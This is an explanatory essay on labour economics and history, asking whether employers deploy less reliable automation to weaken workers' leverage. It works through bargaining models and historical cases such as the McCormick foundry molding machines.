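# Why Organizations Deploy Less Reliable Automation When It Shifts Control Away from Workers

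## What does it mean for automation to work worse but shift control?

Automation means giving machines or software work that people did before. Employers usually justify it by saying that the machine produces more, does better work, or costs less. Since the early nineteenth century, some observers have suspected that employers also automate to gain control over workers. A new machine can change who decides how the work is done and how much the remaining workers can demand, and an employer might value that change enough to accept a machine that does the job less well. Critics have since made the same charge about moving work abroad, company-wide software, programs that schedule and rate workers, and now AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

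Nobody can test the charge until two phrases in it have a fixed meaning: "works worse" and "shifts control".

### Ways of working worse

A hypothetical mail-order pharmacy employs twenty packers to fill orders, and the owner could replace them with a packing machine and four attendants. One in twenty orders has something odd about it, such as a changed dose or two patients with the same name, and the rest are routine.

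| | Twenty packers | Machine and four attendants |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a normal day | 2,000 orders | 2,400 orders |
| Day-to-day range | 1,800 to 2,200 | 2,380 to 2,420 |
| Errors on routine orders | 4 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Errors on odd orders | 20 in 1,000 | 200 in 1,000 |
| Errors on all orders | 4.8 in 1,000 | 11.9 in 1,000 |
| Cost per order | $3.00 | $2.20 |

The machine packs more orders than the packers do, at a lower cost per order, and its daily total varies little. It makes half as many mistakes as they do on routine orders, which are probably all that a sales demonstration would show. But it fails on one in five unusual orders, which is enough to produce about 29 wrong parcels a day, compared with about 10 from the packers.

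Reliability means how consistently a way of working gives correct results, including in unusual cases. By that standard the machine is less reliable than the packers, though it is faster, steadier and cheaper. Predictability is separate from reliability because an error rate can be steady without being low. A pharmacy can plan around twelve mistakes in every thousand orders, provided it can find them. Productivity is another separate measure, which the labor-law scholar Rogers (2020) defines in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change* as output per unit of input. In Rogers's factory example, buying a stronger, faster die press raises productivity, but making workers run the old press at a higher pace does not.

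Suppose the packers struck on ten of last year's 250 working days, and the machine would have broken down on two. If the owner measures reliability by the share of days on which orders went out, the packers score 96% and the machine 99.2%. If a pharmacist measures it by the share of parcels that held the right drug, the packers score 99.5% and the machine 98.8%. The machine is therefore more reliable by the owner's measure but less reliable by the pharmacist's.

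Employers have long counted workers' refusals as unreliability. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the English cotton mills in 1834, complained that the more skilful the workman, "the more self-willed and intractable he is apt to become", and so the worse he fitted into a mechanical system. But a strike and a wrong pill harm different people in different ways. A customer whose order never arrives knows it and can go elsewhere, while a customer given the wrong tablets may not find out in time. It is clearer to count errors under reliability and refusals under the workers' bargaining power.

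### Control, leverage and rent

Control is the power to decide how people do the work, how fast they do it, and whether it stops. It is worth money because a wage contract leaves so much open. The sociologist W. Baldamus, quoted in Nichols's *Capital and Labour* (1980), looked at an agreement in the boot and shoe industry that bound employees to work to their "fullest capacity and with no restriction of output", and asked who can define capacity or restricted output. The employer has bought hours, but the two sides settle how much work goes into them day by day on the shop floor, and whoever has control has the advantage.

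Labor leverage is what workers can win because the employer would lose output if they refused, struck or quit. The twenty packers have a good deal of it, since the pharmacy stops when they do. The four attendants have less if the owner can train a replacement in a week. But they may have more if nobody else knows how to clear a jam, because a small crew that can idle an expensive machine sometimes has more leverage than the larger crew it replaced. Whether automation lowers leverage therefore depends on the machine and on who else can run it.

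Worker rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. If the twenty packers earn $26 an hour and the next best job nearby pays $20, each packer's rent is $6 an hour, which comes to $240,000 a year for the whole group at 2,000 hours each. Workers can win rent through leverage, but an employer may also pay it willingly. One manufacturer told Ure that he kept his spinners' wages as high as he could afford because contented spinners gave him the best quality of work. When an owner cuts rent, the owner gains what the workers lose, and the pharmacy packs pills no better than before. Saving labor time or materials, by contrast, creates a gain that the two sides could in principle share.

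### Three claims and three conditions

The claim that the pharmacy bought a worse machine to beat its packers may mean several things. It may mean only that the owner accepted a worse machine because it was cheaper, an ordinary trade of quality against price that the owner would have made even if the packers had never complained. Or it may mean that the packers also lost leverage, which pleased the owner at the next wage round but played no part in the decision. The serious accusation is that the owner chose the machine at least partly because it weakened the packers. In the clearest case, the packers would still have their jobs if the machine hadn't given the owner that advantage and everything else had been the same.

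Price and leverage are hard to separate. Some of the 80 cents that the owner saves on each order may come from paying the attendants less economic rent, and that part of the saving would reflect their weaker bargaining position. Rogers distinguishes uses of technology that raise productivity from uses that increase the employer's power, meaning its ability to get its way against resistance, but holds that employers almost always pursue some mixture of the two. Rogers also cites the economist Samuel Bowles, who argued that employers may favor an inefficient technology if it limits workers' power and gives employers a larger share of the profits, a trade-off that formal models can make precise.

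A case supports the serious accusation only if it meets three conditions:

- The tool performed worse than an available alternative.
- The people who chose it knew that, or could have known.
- Weaker labor leverage counted in the choice.

Leverage "counted" in a decision if it was one of the reasons, and most decisions have several. Whether the decision would have been different without it is a separate question, and few archives will contain the evidence to answer it.

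The best evidence about performance is a trial in which both ways of working handle the same mix of jobs, including unusual ones. Without a trial, error logs, returns and repair bills from before and after the change are adequate if little else changed at the same time. The comparison has to be with something the employer could have had, whether the existing workforce or a better machine on the market. It also has to cover enough time, because equipment that runs badly for its first year may run well for the next ten, and an employer who accepts the bad year has not necessarily chosen a worse tool.

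The evidence that managers knew a tool worked worse is in internal documents, such as a pilot report, an engineer's memo, or complaints from the staff who had to fix its mistakes. Results that other users had already published are enough to establish that managers could have known. If a manager believed an over-optimistic vendor and had no available evidence to the contrary, the case does not meet this condition, however badly the tool performed.

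Motive is the hardest part to show. The most direct evidence is minutes or letters that mention a union or a strike, although to win a negotiation, managers also talk up machines they do not plan to buy. Timing is weaker evidence, because a port that orders automated cranes just after a dock strike may have been planning them for years. A rejected alternative is better evidence than timing. Suppose the company turned down a tool that performed better and cost no more, and the main other difference was that it left decisions with the workers. Price and quality cannot explain that choice, so the employer needs another explanation.

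### Where the idea comes from

Ure, who published his account of the mills in 1835, approved of machines that disciplined workers. In one of his stories, mill owners facing strikes at Hyde, Stalybridge and neighboring towns feared losing their trade to France, Belgium and the United States. They asked Richard Roberts, a partner in a Manchester firm of machine makers, for a spinning machine that could work without a skilled spinner. Roberts built the self-acting mule, which the workers called the Iron Man, and more than sixty mills were using it by the end of 1834. Ure concluded that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

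This is clear evidence of motive. But Ure also insisted that the machine's yarn was better than the hand spinner's, so by his account this isn't a case of automation that worked worse. He was a partisan of the mill owners, so his claim about the yarn deserves some skepticism, but it doesn't prove that the machine's yarn was worse.

Another of Ure's examples is closer to a case of automation that works worse but shifts control. The fine spinners of Manchester had a strong union, and their employers, unable to cut wages, lengthened the existing mules so that one man did the work of two or three. Ure reported that this was very costly. The longer frames also had to stand along the room instead of across it, which left the yarn more poorly lit. He wrote that the owners went ahead anyway to get rid of "indifferent or restive spinners" and become masters of their mills again, and that without the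 union they would not have done it for a long time. The employers therefore accepted a known drawback to gain leverage over their workers. It is less clear whether the yarn suffered. Ure praised it, and each spinner certainly produced far more.

The modern debate began when the Harvard economist Stephen Marglin (1974), in *What Do Bosses Do?*, asked why English textile workers came to work in factories. Earlier, under the putting-out system, merchants had handed out raw material to people who spun and wove it at home. Marglin disputed the usual explanation that factories had better machines. His evidence, in the abridged text that Nichols reprints, consists largely of factories without better machines. In wool, cottages and factories alike relied on the hand-worked spinning jenny until well into the nineteenth century. Benjamin Gott, a leading Yorkshire factory master, never used power in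 his spinning or weaving rooms in 25 years, and seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Some handloom sheds held 150 or 200 looms, and Marglin found no sign that these differed from the looms in weavers' houses.

He reasoned that if the equipment was the same, the profit must have come from supervision. Workers at home tended to take part of any rise in pay as leisure and could keep back some of the merchant's wool, neither of which they could do in a factory.

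Marglin called a change efficient only if it drew more output from the same labor. He argued that discipline raised output by drawing more labor from workers, and that ending embezzlement only moved money from workers to owners. He did not say that factories produced less, and he allowed that work under the workers' own control might have meant lower output and earnings. His thesis therefore offers control as a motive for adopting a system that was no better per hour of labor than the one it replaced, but it does not go as far as claiming that the new system was worse. He claimed no more in *Knowledge and Power* (1984), where he described the 1974 thesis as holding that the fine division of labor owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to efficiency. Tinel (2013), in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*, calls this a "divide and conquer" hypothesis, in which bosses keep their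 place by monopolizing knowledge of how production works.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, published the same year as Marglin's article, also centers on knowledge and extends the argument to the twentieth century. One of its main subjects is scientific management, the system of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Under it, as Rogers explains, companies captured what craft workers knew and broke production into simple tasks that people with little training could do. Braverman argued that Taylor reorganized machine-tool work to disempower the workers. Once the planning office has a craftsman's knowledge, he is easier to replace and has less leverage, whether or not the finished parts are worse.

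The economic historian David Landes answered Marglin in 1986 with "What Do Bosses Really Do?". Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, compares their arguments. Landes agreed that factories gave employers more control over the work, but he did not think that control alone could have paid for them. Work at home was cheap, and only powered machinery could undercut it. What made the British factory succeed, he wrote, was "not the wish, but the muscle: the machines and the engines". Even without forced labor in the early mills, owners would have hired other workers at the going wage and still made a profit.

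Landes also defended the division of labor as simply a way to cut costs. In Berg's example from the 1760s, a Birmingham button maker stamped at least twice as many buttons when a child placed and removed them for him. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two, so the workshop saved money by not paying a man to do work a child could do.

Berg criticizes both sides. She thinks Marglin focused so much on how factories organized people that he left machinery out of the struggle between employers and workers, though Marx had treated it as a weapon against strikes. She also says neither man took seriously the possibility, argued by the economist Oliver Williamson, that factories saved money on quality control, stocks and transport, and so would be profitable even with cottage equipment. If Williamson was right, Marglin's example of handloom sheds does not prove that the profit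 came from supervision.

Berg challenges Landes with a puzzle from the historian William Reddy. One person using a jenny could visibly do the work of dozens, yet on the eve of the Revolution France had fewer than 900 jennies to England's 20,000. She also disputes Landes's account of the water frame, the spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. Landes described it as a factory machine from the start, but the patented version was small and turned by a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well, and cottagers could have used the machine at home. According to another historian whom Berg quotes, they did not because Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. The partnership did this because cottagers would have copied a small machine in private. In that account, control did shape the technology,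 but Arkwright wanted to control people who might copy his machine.

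## How can a tool that produces less earn an employer more?

An employer whose new tool produces less has less to sell, so any gain has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from a smaller wage bill. The tool shrinks the total that the owner and workers divide, but it may increase the owner's share by enough to leave the owner with more. The arguments below assume only that the manager wants profit and has to negotiate pay with workers who can leave, not that the manager enjoys giving orders enough to accept a loss.

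### Two workers and two tools

The clearest derivation is in Stole and Zwiebel's *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), the draft of their article *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining* (1996). They start from the fact that an employment contract doesn't bind either side tightly. A worker can quit and a firm can dismiss, so either side can renegotiate pay at any time before the work is done. The firm has already trained its workers and can't find trained replacements in time. When a worker and the firm renegotiate, they split evenly what they would jointly lose by parting.

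A hypothetical workshop has two workers, each of whom could earn 1 elsewhere. Output and pay are in the same unit, say hundreds of dollars a day. The owner can buy tool A or tool B, neither of which produces anything without workers. Tool A produces 4 with one worker and 12 with two, while tool B produces 8 with one and 10 with two. If both workers accepted a wage of 1, the owner would make 10 with tool A and 8 with tool B, and would buy A.

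Now suppose the workers can bargain, starting with the case of one worker on tool A. He and the owner make 4 together. If he leaves, he earns 1 and the owner makes nothing, so together they make 3 more if he stays. They split the 3 equally, so his wage is 2.5 and the owner keeps 1.5.

With two workers, an owner who loses one of them is left with the one-worker profit of 1.5. If they agree on a wage *w*, the owner gets 12 − 2*w* instead of 1.5, and the worker gets *w* instead of 1. Splitting the gain evenly means that 12 − 2*w* − 1.5 = *w* − 1, so the wage is 3.83. The two workers together earn 7.67, and the owner keeps 4.33.

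With tool B, the same steps give a single worker 4.5 and the owner 3.5. With two workers, 10 − 2*w* − 3.5 = *w* − 1, so each earns 2.5 and the owner keeps 5.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with none, one and two workers | 0, 4, 12 | 0, 8, 10 |
| Profit if both workers accept 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Wage each worker wins by bargaining | 3.83 | 2.50 |
| Profit after bargaining | 4.33 | 5.00 |

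So the owner buys B. The owner gains 0.67 and the workers together lose 2.67. The difference of 2 is lost output.

Stole and Zwiebel proved a general rule for a firm of any size. Let π(*i*) be the ordinary profit with *i* workers, meaning the output of *i* workers minus *i* times the outside wage. A firm with *n* workers who can all renegotiate then earns

[π(0) + π(1) + … + π(*n*)] / (*n* + 1),

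the plain average of its ordinary profits at every staffing level from zero to *n*. For tool A the ordinary profits are 0, 3 and 10, which average 4.33. For tool B they are 0, 7 and 8, which average 5.

Staffing levels that never occur count as much as the one that does because each determines what someone could threaten at the level above. The two-worker wage depends on what the owner would make with one worker, which depends on what the owner would make with none. Stole and Zwiebel also showed that the result matches the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for sharing a joint gain. Under this rule, it is as if the owner and the workers arrived at the workshop in random order and each collected whatever their arrival added. The owner would be equally likely to find no workers there, one or two, and so collects the average of what the owner's arrival would add in those three cases.

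Suppose tool B produced 1 less at each level, yielding 0, 7 and 9. Its ordinary profits would then be 0, 6 and 7, which average 4.33, the same as tool A's. With both workers present, B would produce a quarter less than A, and the owner would still be willing to choose it, though not if its output fell any further.

### What frontloading means

Tool B earns the owner more because it is frontloaded, meaning that it gives most of its output with few workers, so losing one more reduces output only slightly. Stole and Zwiebel measure this with a frontload factor, which equals the fraction of ordinary profit that the owner keeps after bargaining. The factor is 43% for tool A and 62.5% for tool B. An owner prefers the less productive tool whenever the larger fraction more than makes up for the smaller ordinary profit.

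In one of their examples, three technologies each produce 100 units with 100 workers. Under the first, output grows with the square of the workforce, so the last workers add the most. Under the second, every worker adds the same amount. Under the third, output grows with the square root of the workforce, so the first workers add the most. If workers have nothing to fall back on, the owner keeps a third of the output under the first technology, half under the second and two-thirds under the third.

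The pharmacy's packing machine is closer to tool A if it stops when any one of its four attendants walks away, and closer to tool B if one attendant can maintain most of its normal pace. In any real case, the classification therefore depends on how much the new system produces when somebody is missing.

The same logic applies to whole departments. Suppose two groups of workers each bargain as a unit and could earn almost nothing elsewhere. An integrated production line makes 12 when both groups work but only 3 when either works alone. Two separate lines make 5.5 each, or 11 together. Under Stole and Zwiebel's formula, the owner earns 5 from the integrated line and 5.5 from the separate ones. The owner therefore gives up the savings from integration, because either group could claim part of them by threatening to leave.

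In this model, a union removes the owner's reason to choose the less productive tool. If the two workers in the workshop can only leave together, the owner splits the whole surplus with them once. That surplus is 12 − 2 = 10 under tool A and 10 − 2 = 8 under tool B, so the owner keeps 5 with A and 4 with B, and buys A. Frontloading protects an owner against workers who leave one at a time, so the one-worker yield doesn't matter when a union can take everyone out. Stole and Zwiebel found that a firm does better with a union than without one when later workers add more than earlier ones, as they do with tool A.

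An owner facing a united union needs a tool that runs without any union members. A tool that made 4 with only the supervisors on site, and 10 with both workers, would leave the owner with 6 after an even split, compared with 5 from tool A. Unions are seldom perfectly united, so both kinds of protection may be valuable in practice, but a machine that provides one doesn't necessarily provide the other.

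Stole and Zwiebel modeled employees who bargain for themselves, either because the firm is small or because they matter a great deal to it, as division heads and key engineers do. Critics of automation usually have a broader set of workers in mind.

### When the argument fails

The case for the worse tool in the workshop example depends on keeping the crew at two. An owner can also lower wages by hiring people the workshop doesn't need, because each spare worker reduces the owner's loss if another leaves. Suppose workers beyond the first two add nothing to output with either tool. With tool A, the owner does best with a crew of five, three of them idle. Bargaining then lowers the wage to 1.17 and raises profit to 6.17. With tool B, the best crew is four, at a wage of 1.10 and a profit of 5.60. An owner who can overhire therefore prefers tool A, the better tool.

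This follows from Stole and Zwiebel's general result that a firm free to choose its staffing will keep hiring until the wage falls roughly to what workers could get elsewhere. That leaves workers almost no rent for a frontloaded tool to remove. Some inefficient choices survive. A tool that yielded 10.9 with any crew of one or more would earn this owner 6.72, more than A does, even though an owner who could hire at a fixed wage of 1 would earn slightly more with A. But the margin is much smaller than the quarter of output that the fixed crew allowed. An employer worried about workers' leverage may therefore hire more people, which is roughly the opposite of what the critics describe. Training costs limit this, since spare workers protect the owner only if they can do the job.

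The model also assumes that nobody outside can step in when a worker quits. De Fontenay and Gans (2003) published a comment under the same title as the 1996 article, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining*, and Stole and Zwiebel (2003) replied. The reply's working-paper title, *Involuntary Unemployment and Intrafirm Bargaining with Replacement Workers*, points to the assumption in dispute. In the workshop, if the owner can fill a vacancy before the day's production at a wage of 1, a threat to quit costs the owner nothing, so both workers earn 1 and the owner buys tool A. If only a few outsiders can do the work, the result should fall in between. The mechanism thus applies to workers whose skills take time to replace.

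The exchange did not overturn the averaging rule, but a later paper corrected the account of how the bargaining might run step by step. Stole and Zwiebel had proposed a game in which the firm negotiates with its workers in a queue, starting over with everyone who remains if any negotiation breaks down. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018) showed in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* that this game does not produce the average. Workers at the front of the queue get more than those behind them, because the firm will recover part of the first worker's raise from the people it has yet to bargain with. The firm ends up with less than the average and has an even stronger reason to overhire.

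Brügemann and colleagues also found that a small change repairs the game. If a worker who rejects the firm's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue, nobody gains from an early place, and everyone receives the Shapley value. They judged that Stole and Zwiebel's original reasoning about which set of wages nobody would want to reopen was correct. The workshop figures are based on that reasoning. The repaired game fits the workshop less exactly because Brügemann and colleagues assumed that each extra worker adds less than the one before, which is true of tool B but not tool A.

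The even split matters less. Stole and Zwiebel noted that under any fixed division that gives both sides something, the firm still cares about its profits at lower staffing levels, so it still has some preference for frontloading.

Binding contracts would remove the problem. If both workers could commit themselves to a wage of 1, the owner would buy tool A and make 10. An entry fee could also remove it. Under tool A each worker earns 2.83 more than he could elsewhere and would pay up to that much to be hired. Two such fees plus the bargained profit of 4.33 come to 10, compared with 8 for tool B and its smaller fees. But the workers would need the money, and they would have to trust the owner, who could make 10.67 by collecting the fees for tool A and then installing tool B. Stole and Zwiebel therefore required both a credible promise about technology and staffing and workers who can afford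 to pay, and few jobs meet either condition.

Tool B in the workshop could make less for any reason, not only because it breaks down or makes mistakes. If it made faulty goods that the owner had to replace, its yield would fall, and the owner would weigh that loss against the lower wages. The owner wouldn't count harm to outsiders.

### Comparing a machine with an inflated wage

The owner in Stole and Zwiebel's model foresees that the choice of tool will change what the remaining workers can demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, reached a related conclusion about firms that consider only this year's wage bill. In their model, some jobs pay a rent, perhaps because of bargaining, licensing rules, a national union contract or custom. Firms take these wages as given and automate a task whenever a machine can do it for less.

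Suppose a task costs 27 in wages, and a machine could do it for 24. The worker who does it now would produce 20 in another job, which is the opportunity cost of keeping him on the task. The firm buys the machine because it saves 3. But the economy has spent 24 to free a worker who produces 20 elsewhere, so it is 4 worse off. The worker loses 7, of which 3 goes to the firm or its customers and the other 4 is lost.

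If the machine had cost 18, the firm would have saved 9 and the economy would have gained 2, but at 28 the firm would have kept the worker. When the machine costs between 20 and 27, the firm gains by automating while the economy loses. The width of that range equals the worker's rent.

The worker could offer to stay for 23, which is more than the 20 he can get elsewhere and less than the machine would cost the firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that when firms and workers bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay, they reach such deals and the waste disappears. But licensing rules or a national contract may rule out the offer. The problem that Stole and Zwiebel began with may also rule it out, because the worker can ask for 27 again once the firm has turned down the machine.

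Rents also affect which jobs firms automate. If a machine can do either of two equally difficult tasks at a cost of 24, and workers earn 27 for one and 21 for the other, the firm automates only the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo proved that automation will fall disproportionately on high-rent jobs even when inventors don't target them and the newly possible machines are spread evenly across high-rent and low-rent work.

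This gives a testable prediction. Among people of similar age, education and background, the lowest paid have little rent to lose. Those in the upper-middle of the range have more and should lose the most. The best paid may escape if nobody knows how to automate their jobs. A graph of wage changes against workers' rank within such a group should therefore be U-shaped.

In a paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used American data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender and ethnic background, and linked those groups to changes in 49 industries (Dizikes, 2026, *Study: Firms Often Use Automation to Control Certain Workers' Wages*, MIT News). In the groups most exposed to automation, wages did follow the U shape, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

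They then measured rents more directly. They looked at how much more some industries and occupations pay workers with the same characteristics, how much people's pay falls after they lose a job, and how often people quit, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. By these measures, too, exposed groups had moved from high-rent jobs to lower-rent ones more than other groups had.

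Both approaches gave similar estimates of the effect. Automation displaced workers from jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than their opportunity cost. The loss of this premium, or rent, accounted for about a fifth of the relative decline in wages among exposed groups.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by 3% over the whole period, but that moving workers out of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of that gain, leaving only 0.3–1.3%. They also attributed 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, with 10 percentage points coming from lost rents and 42 from lower demand for the displaced workers.

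The 60–90% figure depends heavily on how much of a pay gap is rent. In the simplest form of Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, the loss is proportional to the rent premium in the automated jobs. If the true premium were 25% instead of 35%, and the cost savings were the same, the offset would shrink by more than a quarter. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for minimum wages and for extra pay that compensates people for unpleasant work, but skill differences unrecorded in surveys are hard to exclude. They also treat rents as fixed, though they argue that the result holds as long as rents don't adjust enough to restore efficient hiring. They point to the observed shift out of high-rent jobs as a sign that rents don't adjust that much.

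If the estimates are even roughly right, much automation was excessive, meaning that it cost the economy more than the labor it saved was worth. The estimates do not show that the machines worked badly. In the example, the machine does the same task as the worker equally well. The model uses the cost per unit of work done and has no separate term for reliability, so a machine that spoiled some of its output would appear only as a more expensive one. Acemoglu and Restrepo also did not collect error rates or repair bills.

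The findings also reveal little about motive. The same pattern could come from managers plotting against well-paid staff, as the MIT headline alone might suggest, or from a purchasing department comparing two prices. The research does establish that profit and productivity are only loosely connected when wages include rent. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes, who gave call-center technology as an example of what might make a business less efficient and more profitable.

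### Paying less because supervision is easier

An employer can also reduce rent without replacing anyone. Bowles, whose argument about inefficient technology Rogers cites, explained how in *The Production Process in a Competitive Economy* (1985). An employer who can't fully observe effort may pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if fired. This premium can be smaller when slacking is easier to detect.

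A simplified version shows how this can favor a worse tool. Suppose the fatigue of working hard is as bad for a worker as losing $2 an hour, and a dismissed worker can fall back on $20 an hour. With an old machine, the supervisor catches one slacker in four. The worker will make the effort only if a one-in-four chance of losing the premium, meaning the pay above $20, is at least as bad as losing $2. The premium therefore has to be $8 and the wage $28. A new machine logs every pause, which raises the chance of being caught to one in two, so a premium of $4 is enough and the wage falls to $24.

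Suppose an hour's work on the old machine produces $40, of which the worker gets $28 and the employer gets $12. On the new machine, an hour's work produces $37, of which the worker gets $24 and the employer gets $13. The employer chooses the new machine because it brings the employer $1 more an hour, even though output falls by $3 and the worker's pay falls by $4.

This differs from the workshop because frontloading lowers wages by making a departure less costly to the employer, while supervision lowers them by making misconduct riskier for the worker. A firm could have so many replacements available that threatening to quit gave workers no leverage, and still pay a premium because it couldn't see what its staff were doing.

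Peter Skott and Frederick Guy applied the idea to information technology in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (2007). They argued that new systems had let firms watch low-skilled workers more closely, which reduced those workers' power. In their model, this can increase wage inequality and also make low-skilled employees work harder. The more familiar account, in which computers raise inequality by making educated workers more valuable, does not explain why low-skilled employees would work harder for relatively less pay.

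However, the wage premium may encourage care as well as speed. Ure's manufacturer paid his spinners well to get careful work. If a monitoring system records speed but not mistakes, an employer who cuts the premium may keep the speed but lose some of the care. The arithmetic above omits this loss because it treats effort as a single thing that a supervisor either detects or misses.

### Why strong workers might discourage machines

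The arguments so far suggest that employers gain most from automation where workers are most able to claim high pay. The theory of hold-up predicts the opposite. Hold-up is one side's ability to demand a larger share of the returns once the other has made an investment it cannot reverse. An owner who expects workers with strong bargaining power to claim much of the return on a new machine may not buy it, even though it would have been worth its price.

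The workshop example produces both predictions. Suppose the owner of tool A could buy an attachment for 2 that adds 3 to output when both workers are present and nothing when only one is. The added output exceeds the price, but by the averaging rule the owner would get only a third of it, or 1, and the workers would get the rest, so the owner would turn it down. Suppose another attachment adds 3 when one worker is alone and nothing when both are present. It would add nothing on a normal day, when both workers are there, but it would raise the owner's profit by 1 because it would weaken each worker's threat to leave, so the owner would pay up to 1 for it.

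Stole and Zwiebel's general result is that firms that bargain with their workers buy too little equipment that makes an additional worker more valuable, and too much equipment that makes an additional worker less valuable. Cahuc, Marque and Wasmer (2008), in *A Theory of Wages and Labour Demand with Intrafirm Bargaining*, similarly found that firms may overinvest when the workers whom capital can replace have strong bargaining power. In their model, firms also have to search for workers. The effect of workers' bargaining power on automation therefore depends on whether the equipment replaces workers or requires them to operate it.

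Rubens (2022), in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, studied a case where hold-up mattered. Coal mines in late nineteenth-century Illinois are a textbook example of employers with power over wages, and mechanical coal-cutting machines became available to them during this period. In Rubens's model, employer power harms workers and consumers by holding down employment and output, but it also lets mine owners keep more of the return on a machine. He estimated that greater employer power would have led to substantially more mechanization. Earlier methods, which take investment as given, would have overstated the losses from employer power by 13% for consumers and 7% for workers, because the additional machinery offset a little of those losses.

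This result comes from a simulation of what would have happened, so it depends on the model, but it shows that a mine owner's interest in machinery could grow as the miners got weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention another cause of the same outcome. An employer that dominates the local labor market must raise everyone's wage to hire one more person, which works like a tax on hiring and makes machines look cheaper than they should. Employer power can therefore encourage both machines that are worth having, by easing hold-up, and machines that are not.

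Hold-up is another reason to distrust timing as evidence of motive. A company that automates soon after its union loses a strike may be trying to weaken its workers further, or it may be buying a good machine now that they can no longer claim the proceeds. Knowing how well the machine performs, and how much it can produce when workers are absent, would help distinguish the two motives.

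## Have employers bought machines that worked worse in order to weaken workers?

### McCormick's molding machines

The most quoted example comes from the McCormick works in Chicago, which made harvesting machines. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, Winner (1986) writes that the company added pneumatic molding machines to its foundry in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. Its president, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting the molders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled laborers ran the new machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method. The company gave up the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone.

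If all of that is right, the case is about as clear as one could be. But Winner, a political theorist making a general point about technology, took the story from Robert Ozanne's 1967 history of labor relations at the company, so writers who cite Winner are repeating Ozanne. The company's records survive, and the economist Luis Toharia worked through them himself. In *Extracción de trabajo y cambio técnico* (1984), he confirmed much of what Ozanne wrote about the motive but disagreed sharply about the price.

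The molders' leverage came from their place in the production process. To cast a part, a molder packed special clay around each half of a wooden or iron pattern, drew the pattern out, repaired any damage to the clay, joined the two halves of the mold and poured in molten iron. Packing the clay to the right firmness and removing the pattern cleanly took the most skill. A union rule allowed each molder only one helper, so the company couldn't have a few skilled men do the hard parts while laborers did the rest. In 1880 a new superintendent had reorganized most of the factory around gauges, special-purpose tools and piece rates, but he left the foundry alone. The foundry kept pace when the factory's output more than doubled in the next few years, so the company had no bottleneck there that a machine might have relieved.

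McCormick had a labor dispute. In December 1884, after a year of record output and profits, the company cut piece rates by 15% and daily wages by 10%. The molders waited until production reached its seasonal peak the following March, then struck. In April they won their old rates back. Output for the season fell by 11% and profits by half.

In March 1885 the company wrote to an Indianapolis firm that made molding machines. It asked about the price, the supply of compressed air, and whether the machines needed experienced men to run them. It also mentioned that it was having trouble with some of its molders. Toharia dated the letter to just after the strike, but Biggs (2002) wrote in *Strikes as Sequences of Interaction* that the company was making inquiries before the strike had ended. *Victory in the McCormick's Strike* (Parsons, 1885), an article in the anarchist newspaper that Parsons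 edited, supports Biggs, because it reported that the company surrendered on April 11. Either way, the company probably saw a connection between the machines and its trouble with the molders, since it raised both in the same letter.

A year later, McCormick was willing to pay more as long as he decided how the foundry ran. When the union's representatives came to see him in February 1886, the company granted higher wages at once, but he wouldn't agree to stop hiring non-union molders or to enforce the rule of one helper per man.

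How strange the purchase looks depends on the price. Toharia found about $70,000 for molding machines in the treasurer's monthly reports between September 1885 and March 1886, and Biggs gives $75,000. Ozanne's figure of $500,000 came from an unpublished company history. A member of the strike committee told Parsons's reporter that the foundry had 84 molders earning about $18 a week on average, or roughly $79,000 a year in total. If the machines had saved half of that pay, they would have taken almost 13 years to cover a price of $500,000, and the purchase would be hard to explain except as an attack on the union. At $70,000, they would have taken less than two years. That was still the company's largest outlay on machinery since at least 1879, but an owner who had no quarrel with his molders might have taken the same risk.

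The evidence that the machines worked badly is weaker than the evidence of motive. Winner relies on Ozanne for the worse castings, the higher cost and the abandonment after three years. The union's journal, which Toharia quotes, offers some support from the time. In March 1886 it reported that the machines had already proved a failure and that the company was giving molders extra helpers instead. The journal was hardly neutral, but its readers knew the foundry. The machines may also have replaced less of the molders' work than Winner implies, since Biggs writes that they took over only one task.

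It is harder still to show that McCormick's managers expected poor results. According to the union journal, farm machinery manufacturers from the United States and Canada watched a molding machine at work in Indianapolis in August 1885, and all except McCormick's superintendent and foreman judged that it would never succeed. Both men were molders by trade, so the journal argued that they must have known better and that the real aim was to rid the factory of union members. If that account is accurate, the company had a warning before it spent most of the money. But it had decided to buy the machines months earlier, and it planned to get through the 1886 season without its skilled molders, a plan it would hardly have made if it expected the machines to fail. More likely, McCormick gambled on an unproven machine because he badly wanted it to work.

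A union that could call out every molder at once could stop the whole factory, so even a poor machine had some value to McCormick if laborers could make castings with it during a strike. Biggs also points out that employers could use a concession to gain time. McCormick restored the molders' wages in April, and the machines were in place by August.

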